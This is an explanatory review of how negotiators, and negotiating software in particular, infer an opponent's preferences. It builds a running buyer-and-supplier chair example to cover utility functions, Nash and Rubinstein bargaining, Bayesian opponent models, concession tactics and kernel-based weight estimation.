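# Inferring an opponent's preferences in repeated negotiation, and the role of predictable domains

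## What one negotiator can know about another's preferences

Negotiators do better when they know what the other side wants. A buyer who knows that a supplier cares a great deal about price and little about delivery dates can ask for fast delivery and pay well for it. But negotiators seldom volunteer their preferences. Tykhonov (2010), in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies*, gives several reasons: people find it hard to make their own preferences explicit, preferences can shift when new issues come up, and negotiators fear that the other side will exploit what it learns, now or in a later encounter. A negotiator therefore usually has to infer the other side's preferences from sources such as earlier dealings with the same party, what people in that position tend to want, or the offers themselves.

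Economists and psychologists study how negotiators infer each other's preferences, but much of the exact vocabulary comes from automated negotiation, the branch of computer science that builds software to bargain with other software or with people. The field needs exact terms because a program cannot act on a vague sense of what a supplier is like. It calls the other party the "opponent", which implies no hostility, though Tykhonov notes that Harvard Business School avoids the word. De Jonge's textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025) has a chapter on opponent modelling, the task of estimating what the opponent wants.

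### Issues, deals and utilities

Suppose a buyer and a supplier have three things to settle. The price can be low, middle or high, delivery can be fast or slow, and the goods can be black or silver. Each thing to settle is an issue, and the issues and their possible values form the domain. This domain contains 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible deals. The number of deals grows quickly as issues are added, because each new issue multiplies it by the number of values that issue can take. AMPO vs City, a ten-issue domain on which Tykhonov tested bargaining programs, contains 7,128,000 possible deals.

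A preference profile describes what one party wants. It gives every issue a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and it gives every value of an issue a score between 0 and 1. The utility of a deal is the weighted sum of its scores:

U(deal) = w₁ · e₁(v₁) + w₂ · e₂(v₂) + … + wₙ · eₙ(vₙ)

Here vᵢ is the value the deal assigns to issue i, eᵢ(vᵢ) is the score of that value, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. A utility function of this form is additive, meaning that each issue's contribution does not depend on how the parties settle the other issues.

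The buyer's weights are 0.3 for price, 0.5 for delivery and 0.2 for colour. The supplier's are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The buyer wants a low price and fast delivery, while the supplier wants a high price and slow delivery. Both want black. Each party scores its best value on an issue 1 and its worst 0, and both score the middle price 0.5. A deal at the middle price with fast delivery of black goods is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.85 to the buyer, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 to the supplier. The same calculation for all six black deals gives the following values.

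| Deal (all black) | Buyer's utility | Supplier's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price, fast | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Middle price, fast | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| High price, fast | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Low price, slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Middle price, slow | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| High price, slow | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Switching any of these deals to silver takes 0.2 from each side.

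Additive functions cannot express some preferences, such as those of a buyer who would accept silver only if the goods came quickly. Tykhonov still uses them in most of the thesis because software can search them efficiently and good methods exist for eliciting them from people. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) also starts from a set of issues and a private additive utility function for each side.

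A profile may also include a reservation value, the utility below which a party prefers no deal. It depends on what the party could get elsewhere. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation scenarios for ranking language models, uses the common business-school term BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", and defines it as the value of the party's best outside option. If the supplier had another customer whose order was worth 0.6, it would refuse the middle-price, fast, black deal. To keep the arithmetic simple, both reservation values in the example are zero.

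### What makes a deal good, and a bid bad

Some of the twelve deals are wasteful, because both parties would gain by switching to another. Low price with slow delivery gives the buyer 0.5 and the supplier 0.4, while high price with fast delivery gives them 0.7 and 0.8. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. It consists of the three deals with fast delivery in black and the supplier's favourite, high-slow-black. No silver deal is on the frontier, because the same deal in black is better for both.

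The frontier narrows the choice of deals but does not select one. A common way to select one is to choose the deal with the largest Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the two parties' gains over their reservation values. With both reservation values at zero, this is the product of the utilities, and high-fast-black has the largest, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The supplier's 0.8 does not show that the supplier is happier than the buyer at 0.7, because the two utility scales have no common unit. This does not affect which deal is chosen, since doubling all of one party's utilities would double every product in the table.

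High-fast-black does well because the parties have different priorities. Delivery makes up half of the buyer's total weight but only a fifth of the supplier's, so the supplier loses little by conceding on delivery and gets a high price in return. Negotiators call this a trade-off, and it requires at least two issues. Tykhonov retells a well-known teaching case about two people who must share a kilo of cherries. Every cherry one person gets seems lost to the other until they learn that one wants only the stones, to make bed-heaters, and the other wants only the flesh, for pies.

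Finding such a deal is harder for the negotiators themselves, because each sees only its own utility column. Under the usual rules, called the alternating-offers protocol, the parties take turns accepting the last offer, making a counter-offer (a bid) or walking away. A session runs from the first bid to agreement or breakdown. Suppose the buyer has bid middle-fast-black and the supplier has refused it. The buyer assumes that any supplier would much prefer slow delivery, and offers it in exchange for a low price. Compared with the refused bid, the new bid, low-slow-black, lowers the buyer's utility by 0.35 and the supplier's by 0.1. Tykhonov calls a step like this, which lowers the opponent's utility without raising one's own, an unfortunate move. The supplier may also take the worse offer as unwillingness to compromise. After comparing several bargaining programs, Tykhonov concluded that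 no strategy can reliably avoid such moves without enough knowledge of the domain or a model of the opponent.

### Complete, partial and no prior knowledge

A negotiator may know a lot or very little before the first bid. In *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus distinguish complete information, where each agent knows the other agents' preferences and the state of the world, from incomplete information, where an agent may know only some of this or none.

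A buyer with complete knowledge can see the supplier's column of the table, and so can work out the whole frontier and will never make an unfortunate move by accident. The buyer still cannot tell which point on the frontier the supplier will accept. High-fast-black is worth 0.8 to the supplier, but the supplier may hold out for 1.0. The knowledge may benefit only the buyer. A buyer who also knows that the supplier has no other customer might stand firm on middle-fast-black, which is worth 0.85 to the buyer and 0.5 to the supplier. Suppliers therefore have a good reason not to reveal their preferences.

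Partial knowledge ranges from a hint to nearly the full profile. The buyer might know, for instance, that the supplier prefers higher prices and slower delivery, but not know the weights. This is enough to rank high-fast-black above middle-fast-black for the supplier, but not to compare high-fast-black with low-slow-black, because the first is better for the supplier on price and the second on delivery. The weights matter because two suppliers with the same likes and dislikes can call for opposite proposals. Suppose a second supplier has weights of 0.2 for price, 0.6 for delivery and 0.2 for colour. To this delivery-first supplier, low-slow-black is worth 0.8 and high-fast-black only 0.4. Low-slow-black now has the largest Nash product (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40), although it was off the frontier with the price-first supplier in the table.

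With no prior knowledge, the buyer knows only the domain, meaning which issues are open and which values they can take. Few real buyers know so little about price, since anyone can guess that sellers want a higher one. Tykhonov calls an issue predictable when a negotiator can reasonably anticipate such general features of the opponent's preferences, and contrasts price with colour, where guesses are less reliable. In the example, a buyer who wrongly assumes that the supplier wants the opposite on every issue will offer silver as a concession, and both will lose 0.2 as a result.

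Tykhonov distinguishes between domain models and opponent models. A domain model describes what to expect of anyone in a given role, such as that suppliers want higher prices. An opponent model is an estimate of one particular party's preferences. For example, a buyer might estimate that this supplier weights price three times as heavily as delivery. On the first day of business with a supplier, a buyer may have a good domain model but no opponent model. A sensible opponent model starts from the domain model, and the standard tool for refining it is Bayes' rule.

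### Revising a belief with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing evidence E if H is true. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing E, the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis under consideration. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

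In negotiation the hypotheses are often a short list of possible opponents. Lin and Kraus describe this approach: the designer assumes a set of agent types and supposes that the other party could be any one of them. Say the buyer thinks the supplier is either price-first or delivery-first, with an even chance of each. The supplier opens with high-slow-black. Either type would open that way, since the deal is worth 1.0 to both, so the bid leaves the odds where they were. Then the supplier moves to high-fast-black. For a price-first supplier this is the cheap way to concede: it costs 0.2, where a cut to the middle price would cost 0.3. For a delivery-first supplier it is a strange thing to do, because it costs 0.6 when a cut to the middle price would have cost only 0.1. If the buyer thinks that a price-first supplier would make this move 80 percent of the time and a delivery-first supplier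 20 percent of the time, the probability of price-first rises from 0.5 to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

All three levels of knowledge can be described as probabilities assigned to profiles. A buyer with complete knowledge assigns a probability of 1 to a single profile, and no bid can change it. A buyer with partial knowledge rules out some profiles or treats them as less likely. A buyer with no prior knowledge spreads the probability over every profile the domain allows, and so has a lot to learn from the bids.

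### Preferences are not strategy

The figures of 80 and 20 percent are assumptions about how a supplier with given preferences behaves, and are not part of the supplier's profile. Any inference from bids to preferences needs some assumption of this kind. If this supplier bluffs by giving way first on the issue that matters most to it, the buyer's calculation will give the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct.

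A negotiator has two things to learn about an opponent. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a competitive bargaining program, separates them into preference modelling, which estimates which issues and values the opponent favours, and strategy modelling, which estimates how the opponent bids over a session. The two are easy to confuse when price is the only issue. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in price negotiations, the simulated counterpart has three hidden traits: a reservation value, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The model under test receives only prices and messages. A seller whose price barely moves might have high costs, plenty of time or an aggressive stance, and a short run of prices may fit all three about equally well.

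Negotiating over several issues makes it easier, though not easy, to separate an opponent's strategy from their preferences. A supplier who is merely stubborn will hold firm on everything, while one who cares mostly about price will hold firm on price and give way on delivery. Roughly, the total amount an opponent concedes reflects their strategy, and their choice of what to concede reflects how much weight they give each issue. This inference fails when an opponent chooses concessions to mislead.

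### What carries over from one session to the next

A single session, particularly between people, may contain only a handful of bids, which is little evidence for inferring a whole preference profile. Earlier sessions can supply more. Lin and Kraus distinguish one-shot from repeated negotiation, and note that some of the agents they survey model the opponent from past interactions while others have only the current session. Repeated negotiations can also be quite different from one another, depending on who and what stays the same between sessions.

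Learning carries over fully when the opponent and the opponent's profile stay the same, as when a buyer orders the same goods from the same supplier every month. The posterior from one session becomes the prior for the next, so the buyer starts the second month with a probability of 0.8 that the supplier is price-first, and a second, similar concession on delivery raises it to about 0.94. If the supplier accepted high-fast-black last month, the supplier's reservation value is presumably no higher than 0.8. A past refusal is weaker evidence, since people turn down acceptable offers in the hope of better ones. The supplier has also been learning, and a supplier who expects to meet the same buyer again has more reason to hide information.

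The same opponent may also return with a new profile. For example, the supplier may have bought a faster production line or be short of cash this quarter. An estimate of the old weights can then mislead a buyer who trusts it. Suppose the buyer sees an even chance that the supplier's priorities have been reshuffled at random. The buyer should start halfway between the old posterior and the original prior, at 0.65. One more concession on delivery raises this to 0.88, compared with 0.94 if the buyer knew the priorities were unchanged. Bargaining habits, such as opening high or giving way only near the deadline, are more likely to persist. Some recent systems try to capture these habits directly. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, a language model reads the negotiation history, summarises the opponent's behaviour patterns and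 then answers as the opponent would. Such a summary may mix habits with preferences, and only the habits are still good evidence after the profile changes.

A negotiator may also meet a new opponent in a familiar domain. A buyer who has dealt with forty suppliers of office chairs has no opponent model for the forty-first, but can reuse the domain model and refine it by counting how many past suppliers had each priority. If thirty of the forty put price first, the prior for the next supplier is 0.75 instead of 0.5, and a single concession on delivery raises the probability to 0.92. Tykhonov describes programs that work along these lines, matching the current opponent against a set of typical profiles, in some cases after learning those profiles from past negotiations. Records of past negotiations usually come from one domain and are of little use in another, so forty chair contracts will not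 help the buyer negotiate a salary.

Tykhonov concentrated on single sessions because many of the negotiations that matter most to people, such as buying a house or a car or agreeing the terms of a job, happen only once with a given opponent. A house buyer has to infer the seller's preferences from the seller's bids and what is generally true of sellers.

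## Complete knowledge in theory and tactics without it, 1950 to 2004

Economists first worked out what should happen when bargainers already know each other's preferences. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's tastes. Much of the later work tries to do without the assumption of full knowledge.

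### What theory predicts when each side knows the other's profile

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, rather than describing how the two parties would haggle. He proved that only the agreement with the largest Nash product meets them all. No other available agreement may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetric, both must gain equally. The agreement must also stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if one party's utilities are rescaled.

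The proof starts by measuring utilities from the no-deal outcome and rescaling them so that the deal with the largest product gives each party exactly 1. Nash let the parties agree on lotteries between deals. If some deal gave gains adding up to more than 2, a lottery mostly on (1, 1) with a small chance of that deal would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. Every available deal therefore lies on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. The next step is to enlarge the set of options to a symmetric square with one side on that line. In the square, only (1, 1) is both symmetric and impossible to improve on, so it is the solution there. Removing the extra options cannot change the answer, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

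In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter over nine small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, because if he kept it the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product only 56. Bill could not work out this solution without knowing what each object is worth to Jack.

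Nash's solution is simpler with money. Suppose the buyer and supplier of the previous section have settled everything except the price of a chair. The buyer will pay at most €100 and the supplier will take no less than €60, so they have a surplus of €40 to divide. If each side's utility is its profit, Nash's solution gives both the same profit, so the price is €80.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived a split from the haggling itself. In his model the parties alternate offers with no final round, and delay is costly: a euro agreed one round later is worth only δ euros now, with δ between 0 and 1. The party that makes the first offer gets this share of the surplus:

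first proposer's share = (1 − δ₁) / (1 − δ₀δ₁)

Here δ₀ belongs to the proposer and δ₁ to the other party. Suppose the buyer proposes first, with δ₀ = 0.9, and the supplier is less patient, with δ₁ = 0.8. The buyer's share is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. That is €28.57 of the €40 surplus, so the price is €71.43. The supplier accepts because it would gain nothing by refusing. As the next proposer it could get 0.1 / 0.28 of the surplus, or €14.29, but because it would have to wait a round, that is worth €11.43 today, the same as the buyer's offer.

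If both parties have a δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.53 of the surplus, and this advantage disappears as δ approaches 1. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) therefore treats Nash and Rubinstein as offering two different justifications for a 50-50 split. Rubinstein's bargainers know each other's preferences and patience, and they agree on the first offer. Real negotiators who make ten bids each presumably lack some of that knowledge.

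### Missing knowledge as a list of types

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi worked out the usual way to put ignorance into such models. Whatever one player does not know about another becomes the other's "type", which is drawn at random from a list before play begins. The buyer's two hypotheses in the previous section, a price-first and a delivery-first supplier, are types. Harsanyi also made a strong assumption, which Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004) spell out in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*. All players start from the same probabilities and all of them know this, so the supplier knows how likely the buyer thinks each type is.

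The buyer still values the chair at €100 but now knows only that the supplier's reservation price is either €60 or €80, and can make a single final offer. Offering €80 always succeeds and earns the buyer €20. Offering €60 earns €40 if the reservation price is €60 and nothing if it is €80, so it is the better offer when the chance of the lower price is above one half. If that chance is 0.7, the buyer should offer €60, for an expected gain of €28. Three times in ten there will be no deal, although a price of €90 would have suited both sides. A buyer who knew the reservation price would earn €34 on average, so the knowledge is worth €6 per chair.

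Game theorists applied the method to uncertainty about patience, reservation prices and deadlines. Fatima and colleagues object that in all these models the probabilities are common knowledge. They argue that in practice a negotiator learns about an opponent mainly from earlier encounters, and that the opponent cannot see what the negotiator has learned.

### How well people infer priorities unaided

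People do not usually start a negotiation with a list of the types of opponent they might face and a probability for each. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) ran two studies of negotiations that left room for joint gain, and compared what negotiators believed about the other side's interests with how well they did. Most began by expecting those interests to be completely opposed to their own. They learned about the possible joint gains as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned earlier earned more.

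Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors and found them unrelated. A fixed-sum error is the belief that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A buyer who makes this error will assume that the supplier also cares most about delivery, and so may make the unfortunate move described in the previous section. An incompatibility error is the failure to notice that both sides want the same outcome on some issue, such as both wanting the chairs to be black.

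Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, reports how often negotiators in a simulation by Thompson failed to notice shared interests. Both parties had exactly the same preference on two of the eight issues, yet 39 percent of pairs did not settle on the option both sides preferred for at least one of them. Many of those who did settle on it thought they had beaten the other side.

In a companion chapter, Thompson and Hastie (1990) used think-aloud comments to compare biased negotiators with accurate ones after five minutes. They concluded that wrong initial beliefs need not do harm if the negotiator discards them early. Not every later experiment has found accuracy to be so beneficial.

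Concessions also carry information, which people can misread. Bazerman retells a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge the same arms-reduction proposal. When they credited it to the Soviet leader Gorbachev, 56 percent of respondents thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. When they implied that it came from President Reagan, 27 percent thought it favoured the Soviet side. Bazerman links this to a habit of assuming that whatever the other side gives up cannot have been important. That is often a sound inference about the other side's weights, and the Bayesian buyer of the previous section relied on it, but it is a mistake to conclude that the concession is worth little to oneself.

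As an easy way to learn more, Bazerman also recommends making several very different offers at once, all worth the same to oneself, and seeing which ones the other side dislikes most. The chair buyer could propose both a low price with slow delivery in black and a high price with fast delivery in silver, each worth 0.5 to the buyer. A price-first supplier would value these offers at 0.4 and 0.6, and a delivery-first supplier at 0.8 and 0.2, so the buyer should be able to tell from the reaction which kind of supplier this is.

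### Bidding without a model of the opponent

Software designers in the 1990s could not rely on such insight. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings used a case from British Telecom, where departments and outside firms had to agree on terms for preparing a customer's quotation. A program negotiating for one of them did not know the other side's utilities or deadline, or even whether a deal was possible. Since an agent cannot optimise a function it does not know, Faratin and colleagues did not try to find the optimal deal. They instead wrote rules, which they called tactics, for choosing the next bid using only what the agent can observe.

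A time-dependent tactic moves from an opening price to the reservation price as the deadline approaches. For a buyer with opening price IP, reservation price RP and deadline T, the bid at time t is

bid(t) = IP + φ(t) · (RP − IP), where φ(t) = k + (1 − k) · (t/T)^(1/β)

The constant k sets how close the opening bid is to the reservation price. With k = 0, the buyer opens at IP. The exponent 1/β sets the shape of the concession. If β is below 1, the buyer barely raises its bid until near the end. Negotiation researchers call this tactic Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. If β is above 1, the buyer makes most of its concessions early, and the tactic is called Conceder. If β is 1, the bid rises in a straight line.

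Take a buyer who opens at €50, will go to €100 and has ten rounds:

| Tactic | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware, β = 0.2 | €50 | €52 | €66 | €100 |
| Linear, β = 1 | €60 | €75 | €90 | €100 |
| Conceder, β = 5 | €86 | €94 | €98 | €100 |

Against a supplier who lowers its price in equal steps from €110 to €60 over the same ten rounds, the Boulware buyer's bids meet the supplier's offers at about €69, the linear buyer's at €80 and the Conceder's at about €91. Toughness gets the buyer a lower price here because the supplier keeps conceding and has as much time as the buyer. If the supplier had to leave after round 7, the Boulware buyer would still be bidding below €60 and would get no chair.

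Resource-dependent tactics replace time with another source of pressure. In one version, φ = k + (1 − k) · e^(−resource), where the resource can be the number of suppliers the buyer is negotiating with. With k = 0 and a single supplier, φ is 0.37 and the buyer bids €68. With three suppliers, φ is 0.05 and the bid is about €52. Another version keeps the time formula but moves the deadline, extending it when there are more rival suppliers to turn to and shortening it as the talks get longer.

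Behaviour-dependent tactics imitate the opponent's concessions, so they need a few earlier offers to work from. An agent can copy the opponent's last move as a percentage, copy it as an absolute amount with a small random change, or copy an average over several moves. These rules can produce quite different concessions. If the supplier comes down from €110 to €100, a buyer at €50 who copies the amount goes up to €60, while one who copies the proportion multiplies its bid by 110/100 and goes up only to €55. If the buyer moves first, from €50 to €60, a supplier at €110 who copies the proportion drops to about €92, conceding about €18 in return for €10.

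Faratin and colleagues found this asymmetry in their experiments, where the buyer did better than the seller with every tactic. They closed part of the gap by removing the imitating tactics, and the rest by no longer letting the buyer always make the first offer.

In those experiments one client and one server bargained over price alone, with three tactics from each of the three families, in two hundred randomly generated settings with long deadlines. Faratin and colleagues expected Boulware to earn the most. It earned a lot when it reached a deal, but it reached far fewer deals than the others. The linear tactic and two resource-dependent tactics that behave much like it earned the most on average. Charging for each message lowered Boulware's results further, below those of the Conceder types.

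They also compared each tactic with a benchmark in which both sides reveal their reservation prices and split the difference. The linear types beat this benchmark on average. This does not show that ignorance is an advantage, because the average covers all nine opponents, including some that concede almost everything at once, and an agent that splits the difference gains nothing extra from an opponent that concedes easily. Direct comparisons of agents with full information and agents with none came later.

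An agent can mix tactics. If the time rule gives €60 and imitation gives €56, and the agent gives the time rule three times the weight, it bids €59. But it computes each issue's value separately, so how fast it concedes on price and on delivery doesn't depend on which concession the other side would value more. Faratin and colleagues also assumed that client and server want opposite things on every issue still open. They knew of exceptions, such as a police union and a city hall that discovered they both wanted the police commissioner fired, and proposed settling such issues before bargaining. That requires the parties to notice the shared interest, which 39 percent of Thompson's pairs failed to do. A few years later, researchers developed methods that trade one issue against another by guessing what resembles the opponent's last bid.

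### The best tactic with partial knowledge

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's preferences may still have some idea of when the seller must close a deal. In 2001, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings asked which time-dependent tactic suits such a buyer in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*. Their buyer considers two possible values for the seller's deadline and two for the seller's reservation price, and assigns a probability to each. The 2004 paper allows any number of values.

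The argument starts from the assumption that both sides prefer any acceptable deal to none. Each will therefore offer its own reservation price by its own deadline if nothing better has come up. A buyer who can outlast the seller need only wait for that moment. The best tactic depends on whose deadline comes first and on whether the buyer gains or loses by delay. Some parties do gain, for instance a supplier who would rather start work later. The 2004 results for the buyer are:

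| Seller's deadline | Buyer gains from delay | Buyer loses from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly before the buyer's | Boulware: hold the opening bid, then jump to the seller's reservation price and stay there | Conceder: offer the seller's reservation price at once and stay there |
| Possibly before, possibly after | As above until the last of the early deadlines has passed, then Boulware up to the buyer's own reservation price | As above until the last of the early deadlines has passed, then Boulware up to the buyer's own reservation price |
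| Certainly after the buyer's | Boulware: hold the opening bid until the buyer's own deadline, then offer the buyer's own reservation price | Conceder: offer the buyer's own reservation price at once |

When the buyer is unsure of the seller's reservation price, the buyer aims for the possible value with the highest expected utility. This choice resembles the single final offer above, except that a buyer willing to pay the higher price may still get a lower one if the seller proposes it first. In the 2001 paper's numerical example, aiming for the lower price was best only when its probability exceeded 0.65. A wider gap between the two prices lowered that threshold, because the buyer then stood to gain more by aiming for the lower price.

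A buyer who gains from delay faces a similar gamble over timing. Waiting for the later of two possible deadlines makes a deal worth more, but the buyer loses everything if the seller leaves at the earlier one. In the same paper's example, waiting was best only when the probability of the early deadline was below about 0.3.

When both sides follow these strategies and their estimates are good enough, the side with the later deadline gets all or nearly all of the price surplus. If the supplier must close by round 10 and the buyer has until round 20, the chair sells for about €60, where Nash would have predicted €80. Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan had reached a similar result in 1999 for agents with the same beliefs about deadlines. Patience affects the timing of the agreement, which comes near the start if both sides lose by delay and at the earlier deadline in most other cases. The 2004 paper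 proves that neither side can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own.

Under this result, wrong estimates hurt the buyer, and optimistic ones hurt more than pessimistic ones. Suppose the supplier would go down to €60. A patient buyer who thinks the limit is €65 loses at most €5, but one who thinks it is €55 will offer no more than that until the supplier walks out, and loses the whole €40. Thinking the supplier can stay until round 12 when it must leave at round 10 is equally costly. An unsure buyer should therefore lean towards assuming a higher reservation price and an earlier deadline for the supplier. A buyer who knows only that its own deadline comes first does not face this risk, because its strategy ends at its own reservation price whatever the supplier's is.

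Fatima and colleagues also had to assume that the opponent uses a time-dependent tactic and that the true deadline and reservation price are among the values the buyer considers. The buyer must be able to pay any price the seller might insist on, so that a deal is always possible. Offering one's full reservation price at once also makes sense only if a deal that earns nothing is still better than no deal, which is doubtful for many real buyers.

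The 2004 paper extends the model to several issues by letting the parties settle them one at a time. This keeps the computation manageable but gives up the trade-offs that a package deal allows. The agents also have no beliefs about how much weight the other side gives each issue, and the beliefs they do have stay fixed during the negotiation. A buyer who starts out thinking the supplier's limit is probably €80 will still think so after seeing the supplier's bids fall quickly towards €60.

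## Learning preferences from earlier negotiations, 1996 to 2009

Before Fatima and colleagues published their model, other researchers had built programs that learn from earlier negotiations. One of the first was designed for a problem in which negotiators have little reason to bluff.

In 1996 Hung Bui, Dorota Kieronska and Svetha Venkatesh studied software agents that arrange meetings. Each agent knows when its own user likes to meet, but not when the others do. The agents could ask one another about every free slot, but that takes many messages and exposes people's diaries. Bui and colleagues had each agent learn the others' preferences from past meetings and guess before asking. If a colleague preferred the morning for nine of the last twelve meetings, the agent can propose a morning straight away. Masvoula, Kanellis and Martakos (2010), in *A Review of Learning Methods Enhanced in Strategies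 of Negotiating Agents*, class this line of work as Bayesian: each agent assigns probabilities to the others' possible preferences, which reduces communication within a cooperative group. Colleagues who want to meet will mostly be honest about their preferences, but a supplier has reasons not to be, so a buyer has to infer the supplier's preferences from its offers.

### Estimating a reservation price

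Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, built a bargaining program called Bazaar that learns about its opponent from the opponent's offers. It starts each session with prior beliefs, which may come from its own earlier dealings or from second-hand knowledge, and updates them using Bayes' rule after each offer. It then calculates the expected payoff of every possible reply, subtracts the cost of another round, and picks the best reply. In principle the beliefs can cover anything about the opponent, including payoffs and negotiating style, but in the demonstration they covered only the reservation price.

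An opening bid is evidence about a reservation price only if the buyer knows how the two usually relate. Suppose the buyer's past suppliers tended to open about 20 percent above their limit. As in the previous section, the buyer starts with a probability of 0.7 that this supplier's limit is €60 and 0.3 that it is €80. The supplier opens at €96. In the buyer's experience, suppliers with a limit of €80 open near €96 about 30 percent of the time, and those with a limit of €60 only 5 percent of the time. The probability of the lower limit falls to

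(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3) = 0.28.

A single final offer of €60 now has an expected gain of €11.20, while an offer of €80 still has a certain gain of €20, so the buyer should offer €80. Both the prior and the figures of 30 and 5 percent come from the buyer's experience.

Zeng and Sycara compared learning and non-learning agents in 500 randomly generated scenarios per condition. They measured joint success by multiplying the two sides' shares of the surplus, so an even split scores the maximum of 0.25. The average score was 0.22 when both sides learned and 0.18 when neither did, and the number of proposals fell from 34 to 24. Learning cannot enlarge the surplus when price is the only issue, so the higher score means that individual deals came closer to an even split. The average split was 49 to 51 in both conditions, so neither side gained at the other's expense when both learned.

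Masvoula and colleagues object that Bazaar needs many probabilities before it can start and that its estimates become unreliable if the underlying distributions change. They also note that the agent has to calculate the payoff of every possible offer. This is easy for a short list of prices but hard for a domain with millions of deals.

### Estimating weights from concessions

In *Learning an Opponent's Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs*, Coehoorn and Jennings (2004) try to learn the opponent's issue weights rather than a reservation price, from which a buyer cannot tell which issues to trade. Their agent uses the offers and counter-offers from earlier sessions about the same service, either with the current opponent or with all its past opponents. For each issue, it calculates the difference between the opponent's last two offers as a percentage of the total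 change.

Coehoorn and Jennings suggest that a small change early in the session may mean that the issue matters a great deal to the opponent. A large change near the deadline may mean the same, because the opponent is making a last concession to save the deal. Both readings make sense if the opponent makes its large concessions late on the issues it cares about (a Boulware tactic) and early on the rest (a Conceder tactic). A change of 7 percent can therefore point to a high weight in round 2 and a low one in round 9, so the agent keeps a separate estimate for each round. If an opponent concedes at the same rate on every issue, the percentages are all the same and the agent learns nothing about the weights.

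To turn past changes into a weight, Coehoorn and Jennings used kernel density estimation. Each past record is a pair: a change d and the weight w that the opponent attached to that issue. The method places a small bell-shaped curve, the kernel, over each pair and adds the curves up. Where many records lie close together, the total is high. In standard notation, the density for one round with n records is

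f(d, w) = (1 / (n · h₁ · h₂)) · Σᵢ K((d − dᵢ) / h₁) · K((w − wᵢ) / h₂)

K is the normal curve, and the bandwidths h₁ and h₂ set how far the influence of each record spreads. Once the agent has seen a new change d, its estimate of the weight is the expected value of w given d. With normal kernels, and ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on a weight, this is an average of the past weights in which the records with the most similar changes count most:

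estimated weight = Σᵢ wᵢ · K((d − dᵢ) / h₁) / Σᵢ K((d − dᵢ) / h₁)

Suppose chair prices and delivery times can now take any value within a range, and the buyer has five records of suppliers' price concessions in round 5. The new supplier has just cut its price by 7 percent, and the kernel bandwidth is 5 percentage points. The last column gives the height of each kernel at 7 percent, as a fraction of its peak.

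| Past change in price | Weight of price for that supplier | Influence on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 8% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 0.1 | less than 0.001 |

The estimate is 0.51 and comes almost entirely from the first three records. With a bandwidth of 20 points it would be 0.40, closer to the plain average of 0.36, because the two distant records would also count. Coehoorn and Jennings used a standard procedure to choose the bandwidth from the data.

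The agent does most of the computation before the session. During the session, it measures the latest change on each issue and looks up the corresponding weight for that round. It can also add new observations as they come in. Coehoorn and Jennings give no rule for combining the estimate from round 6 with the one from round 5. An agent could average the estimates or multiply their densities. Multiplying is how Bayes' rule combines independent evidence, but successive concessions made under one tactic are far from independent, so the agent would soon be much too confident.

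They preferred kernels to Bayesian learning because a Bayesian agent needs a prior distribution, which is hard to supply when preferences are private. The kernel agent takes its starting distribution from the training data, so its assumptions about the opponent depend on which records are chosen. For example, a buyer whose records all come from suppliers who put price first will expect the next supplier to do the same.

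### Using the weights to propose a trade-off

The estimated weights feed into a search method that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 2002. The agent considers deals that are worth as much to itself as its own previous offer. Among these it proposes the one most similar to the opponent's last offer, on the theory that the opponent will probably like something close to what it has just asked for. The similarity of two deals x and y is

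Sim(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · (1 − |h(xⱼ) − h(yⱼ)|)

Here h converts the value of an issue to a number between 0 and 1, and wⱼ is the opponent's weight for issue j. The weights matter because a difference on an important issue should count for more than one on a minor issue.

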